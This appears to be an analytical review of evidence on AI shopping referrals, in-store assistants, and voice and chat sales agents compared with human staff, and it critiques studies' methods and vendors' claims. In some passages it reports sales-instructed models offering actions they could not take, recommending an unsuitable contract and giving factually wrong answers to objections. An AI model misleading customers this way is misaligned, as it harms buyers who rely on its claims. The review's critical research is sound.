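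Google Analytics credits each purchase to the last link the customer clicked. Someone who compares espresso machines in ChatGPT and types in the shop's address the next day counts as a direct visitor. Kaiser and Schulze warn that this understates ChatGPT's contribution, and they suggest tracking several clicks per customer or running experiments on individual sites. Only the experiments would show whether such customers would have bought the machine without ChatGPT. The ranking also depends on who uses each source. People who open a shop's emails usually know the shop already, so their higher conversion rate doesn't mean that emails are more effective at selling than ChatGPT conversations.

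ChatGPT's conversion rate rose during the year, but the average order shrank, so revenue per visit grew only moderately. Three of the four trend models predicted that ChatGPT would still trail unpaid search a year later. On sites selling complex products, such as vehicles or financial services, visits from ChatGPT already converted better than those from unpaid search, email or direct traffic. However, what counts as a conversion may differ between a car site and a clothes shop. All AI services together supplied less than 0.2% of visits by the end of the period.

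### Newer figures from traffic trackers

Adobe, which sells analytics software to retailers, publishes more recent figures comparing visits that begin with a click on a link in an AI service with all other visits. According to Chain Store Age, a trade magazine, Adobe found that AI visits were 38% less likely than other visits to end in a purchase in March 2025, and 42% more likely in March 2026. Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds* reports that July 2026 was the eleventh month in a row in which AI visits were more likely to end in a purchase.

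These reports are compatible with Kaiser and Schulze's results. Their unadjusted totals put ChatGPT visits 31% below the average for all visits, close to Adobe's figure for March 2025. Their data also end about a month before AI visits moved ahead in Adobe's comparison.

The next table adds Adobe's later results. The figures for both Cyber Mondays come from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), and those for Black Friday come from etailment's *US-Black-Friday* (2026). The September figures come from Sugue's *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (2026), and the March revenue figure comes from Search Engine Journal's *Lessons Learned From Adobe’s 2026 Q2 AI Traffic Report*. The last column is relative revenue per visit divided by relative conversion.

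| Period | Conversion, AI compared with other visits | Revenue per visit | Implied order value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber Monday 2025 | +17% | +35% | +15% |
| March 2026 | +42% | +37% | −4% |
| July 2026 | +60% | +53% | −4% |
| September 2026 | +90% | +83% | −4% |
| Black Friday 2026 | +68% | +126% | +35% |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | +72% | +103% | +18% |

In ordinary months, visitors referred by AI bought more often but placed slightly smaller orders. On big discount days their orders were much larger, perhaps because more of them were looking for electronics. Their conversion advantage also varies with the kind of day. It was 38% on Black Friday 2025 and 17% three days later, so comparing two days is a poor way to measure a trend.

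Another tracker, the analytics company Quantum Metric, found the opposite. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that in the five days before Cyber Monday 2026, 3.01% of AI visits ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits. The companies analyze different websites, and a different mix of shops could reverse the result, as in the grocery and furniture example. Findings on browsing also conflict. Adobe's *Traffic to U.S. retail websites from Generative AI sources jumps 1,200 percent* (2025) reports that AI visitors viewed 12% more pages per visit than others, while Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from ChatGPT viewed fewer pages than those from every other source except paid social media.

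Adobe's figures are not enough to rank the channels, because AI visits could convert better than the average of all other visits and still convert worse than visits from affiliates or email. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out that Adobe does not disclose which AI services it tracks or their share of visits. Adobe also sells software for monitoring how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits when retailers consider this traffic valuable.

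### Why AI visits may convert better than before

Shoppers may have learned to use chatbots better, and the chatbots have improved. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, ChatGPT's conversion gap was smaller on sites with younger or more technically minded visitors. This fits the idea that practice helps, but these sites could differ in many other ways.

People may also do more of their browsing inside the chat. Quantum Metric's *AI drives customer loyalty, but doubles abandonment when digital experiences fail* (2026) describes AI-referred shoppers as arriving with their decisions already forming. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about headphones, 100 click through to a shop and three buy. If the chatbot's answers later improve, people who are only curious may not need to visit the shop, and only 50 may click through. The same three purchases would then raise the conversion rate from 3% to 6% without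 any increase in sales.

Checkout inside ChatGPT failed, which fits this account. OpenAI ended Instant Checkout, which let people pay without leaving the chat. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead* reports that several retailers, including Etsy, had seen few purchases through it. Many people seem to research products in the chat and buy them somewhere else.

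AI visits would also look better in Adobe's comparison if other visits converted less often. Shopify's figures avoid this problem because they compare AI traffic with the previous year's AI traffic. Over the Black Friday weekend, visits from AI services to Shopify's merchants rose to 5.8 times the previous year's number and orders rose to 6.6 times, according to etailment. If both figures cover the same services, orders per visit rose by about 14%. Adobe's two Cyber Monday figures imply that the conversion rate of AI visits rose by 47% relative to that of other visits. The companies serve different shops, but the gap is a reason not to attribute all of Adobe's change to better AI referrals.

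### What Amazon and Walmart claim

Large retailers also publish figures about the assistants in their own shops. Amazon announced in 2025 that customers who used its assistant, Rufus, while shopping were over 60% more likely to buy something. The figure compares people who chose to open Rufus with people who did not.

Shoppers who open an assistant are often already close to buying, since people who are only browsing have little to ask. For example, someone about to order a coffee machine wants to know whether it fits under a 40-centimeter cabinet.

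A modest difference in who uses the assistant is enough to produce Amazon's figure. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 shopping sessions the customer has nearly decided to buy, and 80% of these sessions end in a purchase. The other 800 sessions are casual, and 5% of them end in a purchase. Customers open the assistant in 20% of the nearly decided sessions and 10% of the casual ones, and it doesn't change whether anyone buys.

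| Sessions | Nearly decided | Casual | Purchases | Conversion rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the assistant | 40 | 80 | 36 | 30.0% |
| Without it | 160 | 720 | 164 | 18.6% |

Sessions with a shopping assistant could be 61% more likely to end in a purchase even if the assistant caused no sales. Rufus may well have caused some sales, but the 60% figure is not evidence that it did.

*From Scroll to Sold* (Simpson, 2026), an analysis for the market research company Sensor Tower, found an even larger gap. Among 60,000 US Amazon shoppers, those who used Rufus were 2.74 times as likely to buy as those who did not. Simpson concludes that Rufus reveals demand without creating it. Use of Rufus dropped during a sale, when people browsed for bargains and bought less often, which supports the idea that shoppers open it when they have a specific purchase in mind. But without a control group, these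 data cannot rule out that Rufus also creates some demand.

Amazon's revenue claim for its shopping assistant Rufus goes further because it describes the sales as additional. *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025) reports a forecast of more than $10 billion a year. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Grows Sales 10% in North America in Q4 2025* quotes a later figure of nearly $12 billion from over 300 million users, or about $40 per user. According to Smith, Amazon's estimate counts purchases that result from a conversation with Rufus within seven days. This includes delayed purchases, but it does not separate purchases that Rufus caused from those shoppers would have made anyway.

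The group of users has also changed. Amazon introduced suggested questions paid for by brands in November 2025 (Modern Retail, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction*, 2026), so an advertisement may now start a conversation with the assistant. In May 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping and put it in the main search bar. Shoppers previously had to click a chat icon (Modern Retail, *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*). The new assistant reaches more casual shoppers, which could shrink the gap between users and non-users even if it works better than Rufus did. The reported total of more than 400 million users over a year (Constantin, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, 2026) is therefore weak evidence about sales.

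Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, said in November 2026 that the company's assistant, Sparky, increases cart value by 40% on average, according to etailment's *Walmart* (2026), which cites CNBC. People planning a birthday party or a week of meals have more reason to ask for help than people buying toothpaste, and their baskets would be larger even without Sparky. Fang and colleagues' randomized experiment found no sign of larger orders. However, a grocery assistant has more chances to suggest forgotten items than one that answers a question about a single product, so some increase is plausible, but a 40% effect would need a randomized test to be credible.

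### An audit of how general assistants respond to buyers

Conversation records can show how chatbots treat people who want to buy something. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examines such records and argues that general assistants mostly advise and that shops need a separate agent to sell. Tannenbaum's company offers such an agent, Javo, so it would gain if retailers agreed.

Tannenbaum selected 279 requests containing wording such as "which should I buy" from 12,178 English conversations between users and OpenAI models. The conversations dated from 2023 to 2025 and were all labeled as commercial. He then searched the first replies for fixed phrases. Recommending phrases such as "best option" appeared in 22.6% of replies, and qualifying phrases such as "it depends" appeared in 39.1%. No reply contained a phrase from his list of sales steps, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

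This method misses any recommendation or offer worded differently. The absence of "add to cart" is unsurprising, because these assistants were not working for a shop and usually had no cart to fill. Tannenbaum also checked 56 requests with a clearer intention to buy. Recommending phrases appeared in 42.9% of the replies, but he used a longer list of phrases for this group, so the two percentages are not comparable. Qualified replies are not necessarily too cautious, since "it depends" is often the right answer to someone who has given neither a budget nor a purpose.

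In newer answers, GPT-5.4 used no sales phrases for the 221 questions that asked for a recommendation. For the 42 questions with words such as "buy" or "book", an average of 9.5% of answers contained sales phrases. Tannenbaum's company collected these answers while monitoring brands, so the questions do not come from ordinary shoppers. Some answers may also have repeated the wording of the question.

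He then gave GPT-5 nano, a small model, five invented shopping scenarios, once with instructions for a general assistant and once with instructions for a sales representative. The sales version proposed a concrete next step in all five cases and the general version in two. Both clearly chose the right product in only three. The sales version also offered to take actions it could not take in four cases, compared with two for the general version. In one scenario, the model recommended a 24-month contract to a customer who might outgrow an office within six months. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but they illustrate how an instruction to sell can make a model more forward without improving its advice.

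Tannenbaum's audit describes how assistants behave by default. Despite the paper's deliberately provocative title, he does not claim that general models are unable to sell, and the sponsored-book experiment shows that they can when instructed to. As evidence for specialist agents, he cites Javo's conversion gain over GPT-5.2. He calls the source an independent study, but it is his own trial, and he leaves out its doubtful revenue gain over the same model.

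Tannenbaum says that testing whether caution reduces sales would take a preregistered experiment on real shop visitors. One group would get a general model told to put the buyer first, another the same model with sales instructions, and a third a specialist sales model, all with the same product data and tools. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the instructions, and comparing the second and third would show what a specialist model adds. Researchers would measure purchases, revenue, returns, complaints, false claims and unsuitable recommendations. A fourth group with no agent would show whether any of the three agents sells more than the website alone.

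## Telephone sales by machines and by people

A sales call interrupts people, who can hang up at once, whereas people who write to a shop's chatbot have chosen to start the conversation. The best-known comparison of machines and people in telephone sales is *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). The machine it tested followed a tightly structured script and was not a language model. It sold as well as proficient workers, but only when customers were not told at the start that a machine was calling.

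### Loan renewals offered by script

The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a lending company to a call from the machine or from a human worker. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student's re-analysis, describes the offer as a loan renewal on promotional terms that lasted 24 hours.

One of the six groups heard from inexperienced salespeople and another from proficient ones. The other four heard from the machine, which told customers it was a machine before the conversation, after the conversation, after they had decided whether to buy, or not at all, depending on the group. The table is based on the relative results in the paper's abstract, with the conversion rate of the machine that never identified itself set at 100.

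| Caller | Relative conversion rate |
|---|---:|
| Inexperienced worker | about 25 |
| Proficient worker | about 100 |
| Machine, no disclosure | 100 |
| Machine, disclosure before the conversation | about 20 |
| Machine, disclosure after the conversation | higher than with early disclosure |
| Machine, disclosure after the decision | higher than with early disclosure |

In the abstract, the undisclosed machine is "four times more effective" than inexperienced workers. If that means five times as many sales, the figure in the first row should be 20. In either case, telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a machine cut its sales by more than 79.7%, to about the level of inexperienced workers.

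Those ratios do not give the share of customers who bought, which is needed to judge how closely the machine matched the proficient workers. Six equal groups would have had just over 1,000 customers each. If a fifth of customers had accepted the loan from either caller, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 3.5 percentage points each way, so the machine could have sold a sixth more or a sixth less than the proficient workers. A fall of 80% is far too large for chance to explain in groups of this size.

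Both groups of workers made highly structured calls about the same loan, but the proficient workers sold about four times as much as the others. A company that compares a machine with its own staff could therefore find a fourfold gain or no gain, depending on which workers it chooses.

Short, simple calls like these are still typical of automated calling. CNews' *Более половины звонков голосовых ИИ-агентов приходится на обзвон клиентов* (2026) reports figures from Savvi, a Russian supplier of voice agents, on 57,700 calls for 101 businesses between June and November 2026. Outgoing calls averaged 49 seconds, and 54% of all calls went to existing customers or new sales leads.

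### Why customers bought less after early disclosure

Customers who knew from the start that they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Luo and colleagues surveyed customers afterwards and used software to analyze the recordings. Customers rated the disclosed machine as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The recordings did not support this view, since the undisclosed machine performed about as well as the proficient workers on both qualities, according to Sisodiya. The researchers conclude that people were prejudiced against the machine, which was equally competent whether or not they knew what it was.

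A mediation analysis, the method Salvi and colleagues used for sales techniques in the book experiment, linked disclosure to lower ratings, lower ratings to shorter calls, and shorter calls to fewer purchases. The first link is well supported because the researchers randomized disclosure, but the other two are weaker. A customer who hangs up after ten seconds has little basis for judging the caller's knowledge and may give a low rating to justify hanging up. Accepting a loan also takes longer than refusing one, so some calls were probably short because the customer had said no.

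The experiment shows that the announcement itself reduced sales, but prejudice is only one possible reason. A customer might reasonably infer from a machine's call that the company is making the same offer to thousands of people, or that nobody on the line can negotiate the interest rate.

Customers who had used AI before reacted less badly to early disclosure. Many more people have talked with AI systems since 2019, so the loss may be smaller today. However, the researchers could not randomize past experience, and customers who had already used AI may have differed in other ways, such as being more willing to borrow through an app. People have also received many more unwanted automated calls since then, which could have made them less patient with machines.

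Customers bought more often when they were told about the machine later rather than at the start, but the results for the two later disclosures mean different things. Customers told after the conversation but before deciding could still refuse the loan, so their higher purchase rate suggests that a good conversation partly overcomes people's reluctance. Those told after deciding could only cancel, so high sales in that group do not show that customers accept machines, and cancellations would need to be examined instead.

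The EU AI Act now prohibits late disclosure in many cases. Tannenbaum notes that its transparency rules for systems that interact with people have applied since August 2, 2026. People must learn that they are dealing with a machine no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious. Tannenbaum's website trial had no undisclosed agent, so it does not show how much disclosure reduces sales.

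In an article from his own institution, the Fox School of Business (2020), Luo said that sales can fall by nearly 80% if a customer realizes that a robot is calling or is told so. The experiment tested only the effect of telling customers. Someone who begins to suspect a machine halfway through a pleasant call may react differently from someone who is told in the first sentence.

### Calls to truck drivers

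In a later experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found that disclosure did much less harm. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. The platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 randomly assigned drivers, named a load and a route, and asked whether they could take it, leaving the price for a person to discuss later. The sample calls lasted between 32 and 56 seconds.

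The researchers varied whether the chatbot disclosed its identity and whether it spoke more like a person, using interjections such as "well" and "super" or fillers such as "that, uh". The table uses results for the 10,703 drivers in the analysis, taken from Xu and colleagues' online appendix. Each figure is a change in percentage points from a plain call without disclosure, with a 95% interval calculated from the published standard error.

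| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disclosure | −11.1 (−13.3 to −8.9) | +0.8 (−2.4 to +4.0) |
| Interjections | +5.6 (3.5 to 7.7) | +10.1 (6.9 to 13.3) |
| Fillers | +7.3 (5.1 to 9.4) | +19.7 (16.5 to 22.9) |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 (5.1 to 9.4) | +13.3 (10.1 to 16.5) |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (−0.4 to +3.9) | +15.0 (11.8 to 18.2) |

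Without disclosure, roughly 85% of drivers responded and about a third were willing to take the load. Disclosure reduced responses but did not detectably reduce the share of willing drivers, so the calls apparently lost mostly drivers who would have declined anyway. The interval is consistent with a modest loss of willing drivers, but not with anything close to the 80% fall in loan sales.

The disclosure was mildly worded. The chatbot introduced itself as YunYou's AI customer service and a moment later called itself the company's dispatcher, as in every other version, so some drivers may not have understood that they were talking to a machine. The disclosed call also named the company in its first sentence, while the plain call began with only a hello and waited for an answer. Part of the 11-point fall may come from drivers who recognized a company call sooner.

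The trucking experiment is weaker evidence about selling than the loan experiment, because a driver's willingness to take a load is closer to a stated intention than to a sale. A driver with an empty truck needs a load and commits to nothing by expressing interest, whereas a borrower takes on a debt.

Disclosure reduced responses by about 5.5 points when the chatbot used humanlike speech, half the drop with plain speech. More drivers were willing when the chatbot used fillers alone than when it used both fillers and interjections, so adding humanlike features did not always help. Among 572 drivers called both before and after YunYou adopted the new style, willingness rose by 12.4 points. That comparison had no control group, so better-paid loads or a busier season could explain some of the rise.

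Disclosure can also reduce interest in marketing that involves no conversation. In a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* found that labeling computer-generated influencers as AI reduced clicks on their links by more than 20%. These experiments suggest that disclosure usually reduces consumers' response, but that the 80% figure is a poor forecast of the reduction for other offers and audiences.

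The content of a disclosure also matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot arguing for political positions persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to persuade them. People on a sales call usually know that the caller is trying to sell them something, so the only new information in a disclosure may be that the caller is a machine.

### Debt collection as a harder test

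The loan customers received an attractive offer, whereas Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, compared machines and people at persuading borrowers in China to repay overdue loans. Their study is the most detailed randomized comparison of human and machine callers with real money involved, though it tested debt collection rather than selling.

The lender randomly assigned some borrowers who were late for the second time to human callers from the start. Others received machine calls for the first four days of calling and human calls after that. By the end of those four days, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from the machine-called group. Human callers then made up most of the difference, but a gap of 0.8 points remained after 30 days and barely narrowed over the next 11 months.

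Human callers phoned borrowers nearly one more time per day than the machine did, which could explain part of the early gap. To remove this advantage, Choi and colleagues also compared only the first call that each borrower answered. Borrowers who spoke with the machine were 21 percentage points less likely to promise repayment and 18 points less likely to repay that day than those who spoke with a person. They were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds, so the difference arose later in the call.

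The machine had an easily recognized synthetic voice and sorted what borrowers said into seven broad categories with prepared replies. Human callers could depart from their templates and earned more when they collected more. The experiment does not show how much each of these disadvantages mattered. A language model could improve on the voice and the limited replies, but if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, as the researchers suggest, that disadvantage would remain.

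Choi and colleagues also followed borrowers for much longer than the loan experiment did. Borrowers whom the machine had called first were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late on each of the next 12 monthly payments. If sales calls have a similar effect, a company that makes a sale by machine could lose part of the gain on the customer's later business. Counting only purchases made during the call would miss this loss.

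### Recorded messages, dialogue and the choice of voice

A recorded sales message can get a better response than a machine that converses. In *Monologue vs. Dialogue*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 90,000 people to telemarketing calls that either played a message or held a dialogue. The response rate was 18.43% higher for the message. Dialogue calls that stressed a product's usefulness drew a 16.59% higher response than those that stressed enjoyment.

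A recording never mishears the customer or pauses too long before answering. It also requires less effort from the customer, and people may take longer to notice that no human is on the line. Ma and colleagues describe their dialogue system as AI-enabled interactive voice response, which developed from automated phone menus. Current voice agents understand speech much better, so the result may not apply to them. The study also measured responses to the call, and a higher response rate does not guarantee more sales.

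The result still shows why the choice of comparison group matters. A company that replaces a recording with a voice agent needs to show that the agent outperforms the recording, which is far cheaper to run.

Small changes in how a machine speaks can also matter. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomized field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. Statements worked better than questions, and gentle or stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone.

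Jia and colleagues conclude that no single voice is best, because the effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and the day of the week. With so many subgroup comparisons, some of the patterns are likely to be false, so a company should retest a promising combination before relying on it. Machines made all the calls, so the results can help a company choose a machine's voice but cannot show whether the machine sells as well as a person.

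### Sales calls by language models

No published randomized experiment appears to have compared language-model voice agents with human callers in selling to real customers. The closest attempt to compare their selling skills, *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025), used actors as customers.

The researchers, who work for the software company Amity, sorted about 1,000 recorded sales calls by the quality of the agent. They studied around 40 of the best in depth to describe how a good agent works, and extracted product facts, common objections and ways of closing from further groups of calls. They put all this into a long system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that takes in and produces speech directly. In the prompt they print, the agent calls businesses to book a demonstration of a telephone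 system and leaves the sale itself to a consultant.

An actor followed a script as a cooperative, skeptical or annoyed customer, speaking once with a human agent and once with the machine. Seven evaluators scored the recordings on 22 criteria without being told which agent was human. The machine did about as well as the human at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at answering objections and steering the conversation toward a sale, especially with the difficult customers.

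Some of the machine's faults came from its instructions. The prompt did not clearly state that the goal was to book an appointment, and its emphasis on politeness led the machine to let customers ramble. The machine also read out list markers, as in "point number two". The researchers rewrote the prompt and trained the model on 50 product questions and a dozen well-handled objections. Its scores for sales drive and handling objections rose by roughly 20%, though with the most difficult customer it still did slightly worse than the human.

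Kaewtawee and colleagues found these faults by studying the first test calls, so some of the improvement may be specific to those three scenarios. The published error bars show how much the evaluators disagreed, not how much the results would vary with other calls or salespeople. Most importantly, the customers were actors following a script and could not decide to buy, so the study shows where an early voice agent was weak but not how many sales it would lose as a result.

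Objections were also difficult for the system that Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) built in *AI-Salesman*, a small open model trained for telemarketing and given a suitable script for each turn of the conversation. GPT-4 scored its replies from 1 to 10. The average score for handling objections was 6.0, up from 4.8 for the untrained model, but those replies scored only 4.65 for factual correctness. Replies that analyzed a customer's business scored 7.87 for correctness. A false answer to an objection may win a sale that the customer later cancels.

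Zhang, Xin and colleagues propose such scoring as an alternative to expensive live tests. The scoring can find faults cheaply, but they do not show that higher scores lead to more sales. *VoiceAgentEval* (2025) also tests outbound calling agents on simulated users, so its scores may depend heavily on which simulated user is chosen, as the SalesLLM scores did.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. A voice agent can therefore match or surpass people in a structured conversation with real consequences. But job applicants want the job and have good reason to cooperate, whereas a person who receives a sales call may only want to end it.

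The second is a trial that Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered in *Justification for AI Use*. A language model phones people to arrange appointments for a large technology company, and in one group it adds a sentence explaining why the company uses AI. The trial could show whether a good explanation makes people more willing to continue the call. It compares two introductions by the same agent and does not test the agent against human callers.

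### Companies' own comparisons

Companies that sell voice agents claim that their agents outperform people. Vocodia (2025) announced that its agents earned the men's wellness brand Maxoderm slightly more revenue per call than the brand's American call center. The announcement omits the number of calls and how Maxoderm divided them between the two. If the agents received more calls from people ready to reorder, they could earn more per call without selling any better.

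Rezora IO, a startup that phones potential clients for real estate agents, makes a larger claim. Russo (2026), in *Leads Generator Rezora IO Launches AI Voice Platform*, quotes its chief operating officer as saying that its conversion rate was three times a human cold caller's. The claim doesn't specify what counts as a conversion or who the human callers were. In the loan experiment, proficient workers outsold inexperienced ones by more than three times, so a comparison with inexperienced callers could explain the whole difference.

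Machines can have a commercial advantage even if they sell less per call. RadiantGraph's *Study Finds AI Voice Agents Increased Specialty Care Program Enrollment Rates 340%* (2026), a company announcement about calls to patients of a digestive health clinic, reports nine times the call volume of human staff. At that ratio, a machine that sold only a third as often per call would still make three times as many sales. The advantage lasts only while a company has more people to call than its staff can reach. On a short list, machine calls can lose customers whom a good salesperson would have won, and the debt collection experiment suggests that a later call from a person may not fully make up for the loss.

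## Chat agents compared with human sales staff

Two field experiments compared chat agents with ordinary staff, and neither detected a difference in sales. Text chat is an easier setting for machines, because customers hear no synthetic voice and have usually started the conversation themselves. Evidence on how chat agents compare with highly skilled salespeople comes almost entirely from tests with simulated buyers.

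### Human agents on the retail platform

Besides testing the chatbot and the automatic no-service message, the retail platform had human agents answer one group's pre-purchase questions and gave another group a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a human. The averages in this table are calculated from the differences between pairs of groups that Fang and colleagues report.

| Who answered | Customers | Conversion rate | Cart value | Sales per customer |
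|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 15,457 | 6.0% | $27.96 | $1.69 |
| Human agents | 15,579 | 7.4% | $25.48 | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | 29,157 | 7.3% | $26.70 | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, then human agents if needed | 14,888 | 7.8% | $27.10 | $2.11 |

The chatbot's customers spent 7 cents more on average than the human agents' customers. The 95% interval runs from 12 cents less to 26 cents more, or from about −6% to +14%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched the quality of human service. The chatbot probably did not sell much worse, but the data are consistent with both a 5% loss and a 10% gain.

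Compared with no service, human agents raised the conversion rate by about 1.4 percentage points and the chatbot by 1.3. Most of the chatbot's benefit therefore seems to come from answering the question at all, as a person could also have done. The appendix with these comparisons doesn't give the agents' experience or customers' waiting times. The platform normally reserved its agents for problems after a purchase, so they may have had little practice in selling.

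Sales were 25.0% higher with the chatbot and human backup than with no service (interval about 12% to 38%), and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone (p < 0.1, interval from just below zero to 23%). Fang and colleagues are too generous in calling the 11.5% a conservative lower bound on what the technology adds to pre-sale service, because the interval includes zero and the chatbot alone outsold the human agents by only 3.7%.

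The researchers also see strong complementarities between the chatbot and human agents, but they don't report the most direct evidence, a comparison of the chatbot with and without human backup. Their table implies that backup added 15 cents per customer, or about 8%. The standard errors imply a rough interval from 5 cents less to 35 cents more, so backup may have added little. Its cost is also unclear, because the appendix doesn't give the share of conversations that reached a human.

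### Testing whether a machine is no worse than the staff

The second field comparison comes from the 100-site trial of Javo, the vendor's sales agent. Twenty sites already had staffed live chat: seven hotels, five furniture shops, five vacation rental companies and three beauty shops. Their 59 sales associates had been in the job for a median of 25 months and kept their usual tools, scripts, hours and incentives. Tannenbaum compared visitors offered Javo with visitors offered human chat, counting only those who first arrived while staff were on duty.

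Among engaged visitors, the conversion rate was 11.26% with Javo and 11.20% with the associates, a relative difference of +0.5% (interval −5.0% to +6.0%). Tannenbaum used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss too large to accept. The researcher must set that limit, called the margin, before seeing the results. An ordinary significance test cannot show that two sellers are equally good, because a small experiment can miss a large difference.

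Javo passes at both of Tannenbaum's margins, relative shortfalls of 10% and 7%. So it probably does not sell much less than the associates to visitors who chat, though it could still sell 5% less.

Fang and colleagues' chatbot would also pass by the same 10% standard, on both sales and conversion. With a 7% margin, it would pass on sales but fail on conversion, because the interval for conversion extends to a shortfall of about 8%. A reader who chose the margin after seeing these figures could therefore make the chatbot pass or fail on conversion.

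The associates asked about needs before recommending anything in 81% of conversations and resolved an objection in 57%. Both rates were close to Javo's and about 20 percentage points higher than those of GPT-5.2, the general model in the trial.

Javo's conversion rate among engaged visitors was 21.6% higher than GPT-5.2's across all 100 sites and about equal to the associates' on 20 of them. If Javo's lead over GPT-5.2 was the same on those 20 sites, the associates' conversion rate was roughly 20% higher than GPT-5.2's. Tannenbaum also assigned visitors on the 20 sites to GPT-5.2 but does not report a direct comparison with the associates. Fang and colleagues found no such gap between their chatbot and human agents, perhaps because their agents were not salespeople.

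### Two chat windows can attract different visitors

Javo disclosed in its greeting that it was an AI, while the human chat window showed the associate's first name. Some people may write only to a machine, to avoid pressure from a salesperson, and others may write only to a person. The two groups of engaged visitors can therefore differ even though Tannenbaum randomized which window people saw. His comparison of Javo with GPT-5.2 avoids this problem because those two windows looked the same.

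Across the whole trial, 8.07% of visitors offered Javo wrote to it, and 5.80% of visitors offered the human chat wrote to an associate. The gap is large enough to matter, although the rates aren't strictly comparable because the first covers all 100 sites and the second covers only the staffed ones.

Suppose 100,000 visitors see each chat window and write to it at those rates. Javo then has 8,070 conversations and 909 buyers, an overall rate of 11.26%, and the associates have 5,800 conversations and 650 buyers. Suppose also that everyone who would write to an associate would write to Javo too, so 2,270 people write only to Javo. If 5% of those 2,270 buy, Javo must have sold to 13.7% of the others, a rate 22% higher than the associates'. If 20% of them buy, the same overall rate means that Javo sold to only 7.8% of the others, a rate 30% lower than the associates'.

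Tannenbaum planned to address this with trimming bounds. This method removes the surplus chatters from the larger group, first assuming that none of them bought and then assuming that as many as possible did. In this example, the surplus is 28% of Javo's chatters. Since only 11.26% of its chatters bought, the second calculation removes every buyer. Javo's conversion rate among the remaining chatters could be anywhere from 0% to 15.7%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

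A better solution is to compare everyone offered Javo with everyone offered the human chat, because differences in who writes to the chat cannot bias that comparison. Tannenbaum promised both this comparison and the trimming bounds, but his results include neither. The near-equal conversion rates are therefore weaker evidence that Javo and the human staff sell equally well than the narrow interval suggests.

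Satisfaction was also almost the same, at 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for the associates. Only about one in ten engaged visitors answered the survey. As before, different kinds of people may have chosen to chat, which could affect the ratings.

### The cost of a conversation

A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with an associate. Tannenbaum calculated the human figure by dividing the full hourly cost of staff by the number of conversations they handled per hour. Javo's figure covers running and monitoring the model, but not training it or connecting it to the shop. The vendor could charge a shop much more.

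A shop might prefer Javo even if it sold slightly less, because it saves $334 per 100 conversations. If Javo sold 5% less than the associates, the low end of the reported interval, the shop would lose about 0.56 sales per 100 conversations. Replacing the associates would then pay off unless the shop earned more than about $600 per sale before the cost of chat. If Javo sold 10% less, the threshold would be about $300. A shampoo shop earns far less than either amount per sale, but a furniture shop or a resort could earn more.

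The shop also saves this money only if it pays for fewer staff hours. A hotel receptionist who answers chats between arrivals still has to be paid to staff the desk, so moving those chats to a chatbot saves much less than $3.40 each.

### An early test with professional salespeople

*Salespeople vs SalesBot* (Murakhovs'ka, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 professional salespeople with a bot built on ChatGPT. A second ChatGPT-based program played the shopper for both, so no human buyers took part. The products came from six categories, including televisions and coffee makers. Each seller had a catalog of about 30 items and a buying guide.

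The simulated shopper started with only a type of product in mind. When the seller asked a relevant question, the software revealed one of the shopper's preferences, such as how many cups of coffee they drink a day. Asking good questions was therefore the main way to find a suitable product. On average, about four of the 30 products met all of a shopper's preferences.

| Measure | Salespeople | SalesBot |
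|---|---:|---:|
| Correct recommendations | 54% | 44% |
| Preferences revealed per conversation | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Words per message | 35 | 63 |
| Quiz questions readers could answer from the chat | 31.8% | 32.9% |
| Communication rating (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Readers who thought the seller was human | 80% | 55% |

The salespeople uncovered more preferences than the bot and taught readers about as much, using roughly half as many words per message. Their 10-point lead in correct recommendations is of borderline statistical significance. With 150 bot conversations and at most 225 human ones, its confidence interval would run from about 0 to 20 points, and would be wider if some salespeople were consistently better than others.

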